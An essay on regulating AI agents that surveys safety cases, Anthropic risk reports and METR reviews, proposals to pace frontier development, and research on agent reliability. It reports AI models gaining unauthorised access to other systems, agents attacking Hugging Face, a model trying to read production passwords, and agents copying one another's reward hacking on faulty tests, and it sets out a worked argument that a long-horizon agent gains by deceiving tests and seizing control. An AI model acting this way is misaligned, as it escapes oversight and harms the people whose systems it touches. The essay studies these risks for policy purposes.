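If the agent tries in at most one job in 100, and at most one attempt in 1,000 gets through, an attempt succeeds in at most one job in 100,000. By the same formula, 300 jobs without an attempt support the first limit and 3,000 failed attempts support the second, each with 95% confidence. The case covers one named model with a command line and a network scanner, used by customers whose lists are correct.

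| Claim | Evidence | If someone adds a tool | If the developer replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The agent tries to reach an unlisted computer in at most one job in 100 | 300 realistic jobs, some with planted instructions, and no attempts | Needs new tests | Breaks |
| B. Every command that the agent causes goes through the network block | Inspection of the block and of each tool | Breaks | Holds |
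| C. At most one attempt in 1,000 gets through the block | 3,000 failed attempts by this model after testers told it to get out | Needs new tests | Breaks |

Suppose a customer connects an online scanning service and adds its address to the list. The agent can now ask the service to scan a stranger's server. The block lets the request through because the address is listed, and the service sends the scan from its own computers. Claim B is now false, even though the block works as before.

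Replacing the model doesn't affect claim B, but it removes the support for the other two. The 3,000 failed attempts came from the old model, and a stronger one might find a flaw on its first try. Even for the old model, the evidence is weaker than it looks if the attempts were variations on 30 ideas, because the formula assumes independent attempts.

### Stating the assumptions behind a test

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions that connect their test results to a claim of safety. For an existing model, the developer would have to justify assuming that the testers considered every route to harm, that failure at a test task indicates the model can't do the real task, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities.

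In the server example, a developer might find that the agent can't exploit any flaw in a test network. This is reassuring only if the agent has no other way in. It could still break into the real network by persuading an employee to email it a password.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse. Experts can work out what criminals are likely to try, and a developer can give its testers more access to the model than criminals will have. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions when an AI system might act on its own, because it could find a route that no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the test. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to stop training before the model gains a dangerous ability. Barnett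 and Thiergart say no method exists to estimate the gap between the warning signs and the ability, or even to establish that there is one.

Barnett and Thiergart would have independent experts review each list. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger, or if the developer couldn't adequately justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". A regulator who applied this standard strictly today would probably halt work on the most capable agents. Barnett and Thiergart would still have developers run the tests, because the results are informative even when they can't establish safety.

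Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows what can happen when an assumption is false. It describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth only after finding transcripts that the search had missed.

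If the developer had had to write down "the test environment has no internet access" and explain how it knew, someone might have checked. But a duty to declare assumptions works only for those that someone notices, and Barnett and Thiergart's own list of assumptions, which they say isn't exhaustive, doesn't include isolation.

### Anthropic's risk reports as a trial

Anthropic has been writing arguments of this kind since October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was very low. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible obligations under its own policy, and published it with an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic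 Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

By August 2026, the reports had grown to 186 pages and covered unreleased models. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE, the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, which combine all three kinds of argument. The claim about inability is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several claims are about disposition, including that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped Anthropic's notice. Others are about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would be likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it if the misalignment were pervasive and unknown. The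 company also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, which is the first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list. One limitation it acknowledges is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing.

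Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

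This result is unfavourable for anyone who hopes to use the same argument for stronger models. More capable models will undermine the part that Jurkovic and colleagues found most convincing, and the argument would then have to rely on the other parts, which they trusted less.

METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said in August that AI hadn't yet doubled the company's pace of progress, the point at which it thought the risk might become an issue. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

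Neither review could force Anthropic to stop anything. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company's revised policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic has therefore tried out a duty to argue that its systems are safe, with no duty to stop if the argument is inadequate.

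### Can reviewers catch a bad argument?

A company knows far more about its systems than any reader of its safety case, so it can write one that is persuasive but wrong. Buhl and colleagues cite critics in other industries who think safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence about whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

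Their defenders reply that mistakes are easier to find when a developer has to set out each step. Anthropic's February 2026 report gives this some support. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) adds that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model. In its March review of the model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) also found several claims weak but accepted the conclusion, based in part on weeks of use without a major incident.

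If the developer bears the burden of proof, a regulator should reject the February report, even though its conclusion was probably right, and require Anthropic to return with better evidence. This standard would sometimes delay a safe system, but if regulators accept bad arguments whenever they believe the conclusion, companies have little reason to write good ones.

The regulator may also lack the expertise to judge these arguments. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the US government is short of technical experts, and a high spending trigger helps only by limiting the number of companies it has to review to perhaps five or ten in the US. Governments could rely on outside reviewers such as METR. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR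 has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A law could give reviewers authority that a company can't revoke, but finding experts with no ties to the industry would be harder.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the investigation took this approach. Confidentiality limits how much evaluators can publish. For example, Anthropic made redactions to METR's assessment of research acceleration.

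Cotra also doubts that the field is ready to verify safety cases. Companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have outsiders generate evidence first. These problems are a strong reason not to treat an approved safety case as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to delay requiring safety cases, because a legal duty to state precise claims would help with the imprecision.

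Developers also mostly write their own tests, and can choose ones they expect to pass. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would make this harder by requiring a developer to defend its choice of test to outside experts. Some companies already publish part of what such a defence would need. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains what each of its methods can reveal and where it falls short. Anthropic's August report disclosed that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), which a company that cared only about appearances would have left out. But a reviewer who sees only the finished report can't tell what is missing, so a legal duty to defend tests would need to give reviewers access to the underlying records.

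### The running example as a duty to argue

A drafter could combine these proposals by replacing the invented requirement on refusals with this: "A company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI may run a model as an agent, internally or for customers, only after an independent reviewer accepts the company's argument that the agent will cause no more than one unauthorised intrusion a year. The company must justify the assumptions behind every test. If an assumption fails, or the system changes beyond the stated scope, the company must stop running the agent until the reviewer accepts a new argument."

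| Part | Original | Rewritten as a duty to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | The model | The company, and each agent it runs or sells |
| Trigger | Missing | Annual spending of $1 billion, then each new agent or change beyond the stated scope |
| Measure of safety | At least 99% of requests refused | No more than one expected intrusion a year across all use |
| Test | A set of prompts | Whatever evidence the argument needs, with its assumptions justified |
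| Responsible party | Missing | The company, with an independent reviewer |

The limit is annual because even a low rate per job can add up to a lot of harm. If an agent sends one stray command in every 100,000 jobs and completes 10 million jobs a month, it will send 100 stray commands a month. If the company ran ten times as many agents, it would have to make each job ten times safer to stay within the annual limit.

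A rule that developers must argue their systems are safe would need an exception for the tests that supply the evidence. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, so a developer would need to make a smaller safety case for the test environment before testing. Legislators would also need to keep the permission rule for firms whose spending is below the threshold.

It might not be possible for any company to write a safety argument for the most capable agents that a strict reviewer would accept. The rule would then prohibit those agents until someone found a way to show that they were safe.

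## The view that some systems should not be built before safety can be shown

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that the law should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They use the term for agents that plan over a long time horizon far more effectively than people can.

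### Why a good test result might mean little

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers may become able to build an agent that plans over long periods far better than people do.
2. Such an agent chooses its actions to achieve a goal, such as collecting as much reward as possible over the whole period. The reward might be the profit of an online shop.
3. People can withhold the reward. If the agent has the opportunity, it can therefore collect more by deceiving people or removing their control.
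4. An agent that can work this out can also work out that people will stop it if it misbehaves in a test, so it has reason to behave well until it is in real use.
5. Testers who give the agent a real opportunity to take control risk a disaster. Testers who don't will learn little about what it would do with one.
6. The law should therefore control whether anyone builds such an agent, without waiting for test results.

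An agent's incentive to remove human control depends heavily on how far ahead it plans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent receives one unit of reward a day, with a 1% chance each day that people stop the reward permanently. Taking control would take 30 days, during which the agent would receive no reward, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If it plans 10 days ahead, it can expect about 9.5 units by cooperating and none by trying to take control. If it plans 1,000 days ahead, it can expect about 99 units by cooperating, because people will almost certainly stop the reward at some point, but 970 if it succeeds in taking control. Over the longer period, trying to take control gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above about 10%, and greater capability raises that chance.

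### Which steps anyone can check now

Planning ability is the easiest part to measure, because testers can give agents and people the same long projects. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports first results from an evaluation in which agents attempted open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers, even though AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to verify. Those agents probably weren't long-term planners of the kind that worry Cohen and colleagues. Such results go out of date quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with better models and scaffolds.

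It is less clear whether training produces agents that pursue reward at all. The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) objects that reinforcement learning doesn't require a system to value reward, since it only makes the responses that led to reward more likely. This is a good objection to the argument that the agent wants the reward itself, but it is less effective if the agent has some other long-term goal. If a company tells the server agent to keep its network secure for five years, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could no longer do the job. Researchers can test whether current agents resist shutdown, although good behaviour by a weak agent doesn't settle how a stronger one would act.

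Researchers can also check whether current models recognise tests, and some do. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, which shows that testing capable agents can be dangerous. But those tests were also informative, because the agents' behaviour was visible in the records and people investigated it. The claim that tests would fail to expose a sufficiently capable agent is still a prediction. Testing such an agent is not enough to confirm it, because a safe agent and a dangerous one that hid its intentions would both pass.

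A regulator that can't rely on tests needs another way to identify the forbidden agents. Cohen and colleagues would call a system "dangerously capable" if its developer used enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. To enforce the prohibition, they propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. A regulator could apply their definition before training begins, but like any compute threshold, it would become less effective as better algorithms produced the same abilities with less compute.

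### Counting an agent's actions

Osogami (2025), in *Position*, a paper from IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo, agrees that nobody should build the most capable planners but considers training compute a poor way to identify risky agents, because much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computation while it runs. That computation is also hard to regulate, since agents can store results for later or reach a decision together, which makes it unclear where one run ends. Osogami would instead regulate the sequence of actions an agent takes autonomously, regardless of how its developer built it.

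A developer defines which actions an agent can take and can exclude any that are obviously harmful. Short combinations of the remaining actions add little risk, but nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of optimised actions in a row are safe, so Osogami would prohibit sequences that long. In the simplest form of the rule, if experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk, a regulator may treat every sequence of up to T actions as low risk and let agents take T in a row. For example, if the server agent has a good record with up to 50 commands between reviews, its deployer may allow 51.

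This adds a way to relax a prohibition gradually as evidence accumulates. An inspector can also count actions in a log without knowing how much compute the developer used or the state of the outside world. Earlier research on low-impact agents required knowing the state of the outside world, which is rarely possible beyond simple simulated environments.

However, whether an action is harmless often depends on circumstances. Amazon's Kiro did its damage with a deletion, but a developer can't ban all deletions by a coding agent. Experience also covers only a tiny part of what is possible, since an agent with 50 commands can combine them into more than 300 million sequences of five. If an agent plans far ahead, it also has a reason to behave well through every short sequence so that people raise the limit, which is the original problem with testing.

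A drafter would also have to define "action". One command can run a program that the agent wrote, and that program may do thousands of things. An agent could also pass its job to a second agent whose count starts at zero. The rule would need to count what these programs do and add up the actions of all agents working on the same job.

### The 2026 proposals for delay

Cohen and colleagues proposed their prohibition for agents that developers might build one day. By mid-2026, employees of the leading companies were worried about the automation of AI research, a nearer prospect. More than 1,100 of them had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) by 28 July, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter warns of a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Its signatories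 include Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei.

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but it doesn't call for an immediate one. The signatories say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A request for tools is easy to support, but it leaves the hard decisions for later. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

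In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to achieve this. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

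The most specific proposal is a waiting period. A company with a frontier model that has significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding. The rule restricts a use of the model, so it applies wherever the model's research ability came from. But the "significantly greater" threshold gives companies a reason to improve their models in many small steps. A drafter could prevent this by requiring that each new model be compared with the best one that has already completed its wait.

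This differs from a general pause because development would continue. During the wait, a company could still sell the new model and use older ones for research. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because of the benefits AI could bring. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and he would stop building it if that belief changed. One reason is that safety depends partly on how well researchers can look inside a model. If they could reliably identify an agent's goals that way, they wouldn't have to rely on its behaviour in tests. Cohen and colleagues would forbid the most dangerous agents by default, whereas Amodei would allow development unless the government found an unacceptable risk.

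Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

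The delay may hurt Anthropic and still gain the world little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland supports the waiting period but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China.

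That lead is also the main reason given against slowing down in one country. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that slower US progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This is plausible for a delay of months. Over several years, Chinese companies could catch up and stop depending on American work, so a long delay would probably need an agreement.

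Another dispute is whether delay should depend on a safety argument. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that a company which stops only when it can't defend a model as safe may stop too late, because someone could already have stolen the methods for building it. Westover also expects that pressure to continue development will lead to approval of weak safety cases. One alternative is a six-month wait for every new model, whatever its test results. This rule is much easier to apply than a judgement about risk, but it would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

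### Checking a slowdown through computing records

A limit on AI research is of little use if companies can ignore it unnoticed. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company account for all its computing time by logging every job, classifying the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publishing the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In an illustrative example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%.

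A legislator could use such records to cap the share that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean's summary of the proposal gives a rough estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI research, by a year. The records could also help enforce Amodei's waiting period, because they would show which model a company used internally and which research jobs it started. An auditor could then check whether the company had used a new model to develop its successor too soon.

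Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies want to evade. A company might use computers outside the records or label capabilities research as safety work, and many projects serve both purposes. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Even accurate records measure only the computing time used for research, and researchers may achieve more with each hour as algorithms improve.

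### Would delay protect the companies that propose it?

Axios reported in December 2026, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, for example because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The charge is worth taking seriously because mandatory assessments and resident evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than a small one, and an agency with discretion to block models might be gentler with companies it knows well. Westover, who wants a stricter slowdown, also worries about favouritism in judging safety cases.

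Parts of the plan fit poorly with the charge that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competition. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. A company seeking protection would more likely want one weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. The waiting period also falls on companies with the strongest models, which gives their rivals time to catch up. To reduce the remaining danger of favoritism, lawmakers could exempt small developers far from the frontier and publish the reasons for each decision to block a model. Anthropic's motives don't determine whether a delay would reduce risk.

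### Resilience instead of delay

Kapoor and colleagues argue against delay for a different reason. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. They say that AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics neglect such bottlenecks, and they fault those critics for treating slower capability growth as the main way to keep society safe. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they focus on resilience. In the server example, that might mean helping companies fix security flaws faster and recover from attacks.

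Resilience has an advantage over all the rewritten requirements because nobody has to define or test the attacker first. A well-defended server is harder to break into whether the attacker is a chatbot's user, an agent or a thousand agents. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, so they disagree with advocates of delay mostly about priorities.

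Their point about bottlenecks is more convincing for medicine and employment than for agents inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents didn't need hospitals or employers to adopt them before they attacked Hugging Face. A company can also put a new model to work on its own research without waiting for society to change. Whether that research would accelerate sharply is uncertain, and the rejected papers are some evidence that it wouldn't yet.

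Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies to worries about excessive regulation by arguing that stopping too much AI development would do far less harm than stopping too little, and that people are unlikely to forget to restart something so useful. This argument is persuasive if the chance of a catastrophe is substantial, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that chance is tiny or who expects a less careful country to continue development.

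### The running example as a limit on building

A drafter could replace the invented requirement on refusals with this: "No developer may train a model with resources that could produce an agent better than expert teams at planning month-long break-ins, unless a regulator has accepted evidence of safety beyond the model's behaviour in tests. Developers may train less capable models, but for 90 days they may not use a significantly stronger one to improve its successors. A person must review any agent's work after every 50 commands."

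| Part | Original | Rewritten as a limit on building |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | The model | Training, the use of new models in AI research, and sequences of commands |
| Trigger | Missing | Planned training resources, then a significant gain in capability, then the 50th command |
| Measure of safety | At least 99% of requests refused | Evidence beyond test behaviour for the strongest models, and limits on use for the rest |
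| Test | A set of prompts | Review of the evidence, with audits of computing records and command logs |
| Responsible party | Missing | The developer for training and research, the deployer for reviews of commands |

The prohibition takes effect before a dangerous model exists that could escape or be stolen. The limit on commands protects less, since an agent could scan a stranger's server with its first command, and the permission rule would still have to block it.

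The regulator would have to forecast what a given amount of resources could produce. If the forecast is too low, a developer could legally train the agent that the rule was supposed to prevent. If it is too high, the rule will stop a useful and harmless model, and nobody will be able to discover the mistake by testing it.

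## Does a model's tested safety carry over to agents and groups of agents?

The invented requirement accepts a model that refuses harmful requests in 99% of test prompts. An agent makes many decisions during one job, so the same percentage protects people much less. If the agent keeps a rule 99% of the time at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in n decisions is

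1 − 0.99^n

The chance that the agent has broken the rule at least once passes 50% at the 69th decision and reaches about 87% at the 200th. To cut that chance to 1% over 200 decisions, the agent would have to keep the rule in about 99.995% of its decisions.

Only decisions in which the agent could break the rule count towards n. The server agent has no opportunity to attack a stranger when it reads a log file, so a job with 200 relevant decisions would be long. Even so, longer jobs seem to bring more violations. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, reports at least one violation in 12% of runs on the simplest tasks in one test suite and in 60% of runs on the longest.

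### Why real failures aren't independent

Suppose an agent breaks the rule at all 200 decisions in 1% of jobs, perhaps because something in those customers' instructions confuses it, and never breaks it in the rest. It still keeps the rule at 99% of all decisions, but only 1% of jobs contain a violation, compared with 87% if violations were independent. Each of those bad jobs is far worse, though, because it contains 200 violations.

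Correlation can also make a good test result misleading. Suppose the chance of a violation is 0.1% at each of an agent's first 100 decisions, then rises to 1.9% at each of the next 100 because the agent's history has become long and cluttered. A tester who stopped after 100 decisions would predict at least one violation in 18% of 200-decision jobs, but the true figure would be 87%.

There is evidence that agents are more likely to break a safety rule when it was given much earlier in a long conversation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 103 scenarios with no attacker. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks it to carry on cleaning. GPT-5.5 finished the job but broke the earlier safety rule in 12.4% of runs when the rule was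 far back in the conversation. The rate was 1.0% both when the latest request repeated the rule and when the conversation was short. The model was able to follow the rule, but a short test would have missed the problem.

Shen and colleagues also prove a version of the formula that doesn't assume independence. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity is at least ε, whatever has happened before, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 opportunities, the chance is at least 63%. Assuming a minimum risk at every opportunity is a strong assumption, though, because software that blocks the forbidden action could reduce the risk at some opportunities to zero.

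Mistakes can make further mistakes more likely too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference. The researchers also had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the original error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

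How often an agent notices and repairs its errors therefore matters a lot. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an unrepaired error has a 5% chance at each step of becoming an irreversible failure. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% do. But repair is less useful for safety than for ordinary work, because the server agent can correct a bad configuration file but can't undo an attack on a stranger's server.

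Results pooled across tasks make it hard to tell whether an agent becomes more or less reliable as it works. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of work a task would take a person. He later concluded that the rate probably declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of tasks could produce the same pattern. If agents fail hard tasks early, the runs that last are mostly on easy tasks, so the pooled failure rate falls even if no agent has become more reliable. This research concerns failure to finish a task, but the objection applies equally to a company that cites its agents' low rate of violations late in long jobs.

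Some violations arise only from a combination of steps. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary to an outsider. Each step might pass a check on its own. In 357 recorded runs, agents on communication tasks had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps once they had reached even a mildly risky state. On technical tasks the chance stayed below 5% from any state, so an average across both kinds of task would be misleading for each.

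### From a model to an agent

In 2024, researchers found that models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when controlling a web browser. But *AgentHarm* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 still refused at least 75% of its harmful agent tasks when nobody tried to jailbreak them. Refusal rates were consistently higher in chat, reaching 95% for Claude.

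Newer models still show the gap. In the February 2026 tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden tool call in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. When they called at least one tool, all six models stayed within the rules in only 11% to 24% of runs. The scoring was strict, since in most of the test's domains any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. Still, much of Claude's lead came from not acting, which is of little use in an agent.

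One of Claude's runs suggests how a model's safety can fail to carry over when the model runs inside a scaffold. The prompt told Claude to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security policies. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as manipulation and resolved not to go along with it. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys anyway, because it reasoned that the tools had their own access controls. They did, and those controls blocked the attempt. A firm that builds an agent may be making the opposite assumption, that the agent needs few controls because the model has had safety training.

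Gupta and colleagues examined the internal activity of five open models to find a cause. They found a pattern of activity associated with refusing, and in four of the five models it weakened when tools were available. In all five, weaker activity predicted an unsafe tool call fairly well. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and it did so mostly by making the model stop using tools. The weakened activity is therefore only part of the explanation.

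### Why safety might be harder to generalise

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the link between a task and a safe way of doing it is more complicated than the link between the task and a way of doing it that need not be safe. An agent that has learned to act safely on its training tasks may therefore act unsafely on a new one, even if it can do the new task well.

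They trained pairs of agents by imitation, with one agent copying a teacher that ignored safety and the other copying a safe teacher. The table gives the average distance between each agent's actions and its teacher's. The two settings use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
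| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer-records agent | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer-records agent | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The customer-records agent was a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained to imitate GPT-5.2. One version was taught safety rules, including telling users before saving personal information and warning them about invalid email addresses, while the other ignored safety. Both versions imitated their teachers about equally well on training tasks. On new tasks, the error rose by 57% for the safe version and by 7% for the other.

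The theorem concerns a much simpler machine. Its state x changes at each moment according to

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + D w(t)

where u is the controller's action, w is an outside disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is another matrix, Q, which sets how much each departure from the target state costs. For each task, K_unsafe(Q) is the best controller if one ignores the worst disturbances, and K_safe(Q) is the best one for withstanding them. The theorem compares the Lipschitz constants of these two mappings. A Lipschitz constant is the most that an output can change for a given change in the input. If it is high, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, so examples of one task teach little about the other. Under certain technical conditions,

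Lip(K_safe) ≥ [α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] × Lip(K_unsafe)

Here ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix, R sets the penalty for acting, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the strongest effects of A, B and R coincide. In the simplest case, the state is a single number and B, R and α all equal 1, so the factor in square brackets is 1/(6A). If A is 0.05, the factor is about 3.3, and safe control is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. If A is 0.2, the factor is about 0.8, and the theorem no longer establishes that safe control is more sensitive. In simulations, Slutzky and colleagues found that safe control was consistently more sensitive, even in such cases.

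The theorem shows that a system can be perfectly safe on every training task and still have poor safety on new ones, and that in at least one kind of system the difficulty lies in the problem itself. It doesn't show that this is true of language models. A language model's task is a sentence, its behaviour isn't linear, and nobody can write down the ideal safe response as a formula. The theorem also covers only resistance to disturbances, and uses sensitivity as a proxy for difficulty of learning. The customer-records experiment is more relevant, but it used one small model and one training method, and it measured distance from a teacher rather than harm. The experiment is a good reason to include unfamiliar tasks in a safety test, but it is weaker evidence that better training can't close the gap in safety between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

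### From one agent to many

Models that are each safe alone can be harmful in combination. One way this happens is that agents copy bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

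Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which a program had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Given these figures, testing agents singly can reveal little about how a team will behave. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, about one agent per team would cheat on average, and at least one would cheat in about 69% of teams. If the agents share a record, the first accepted cheat in any of those teams could lead nearly all the others to follow. The solo rate is then a better guide to how often cheating starts to spread than to how many agents will cheat.

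Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute. The "accepted" label works as permission, and the code itself shows a method that passes when every honest attempt has failed.

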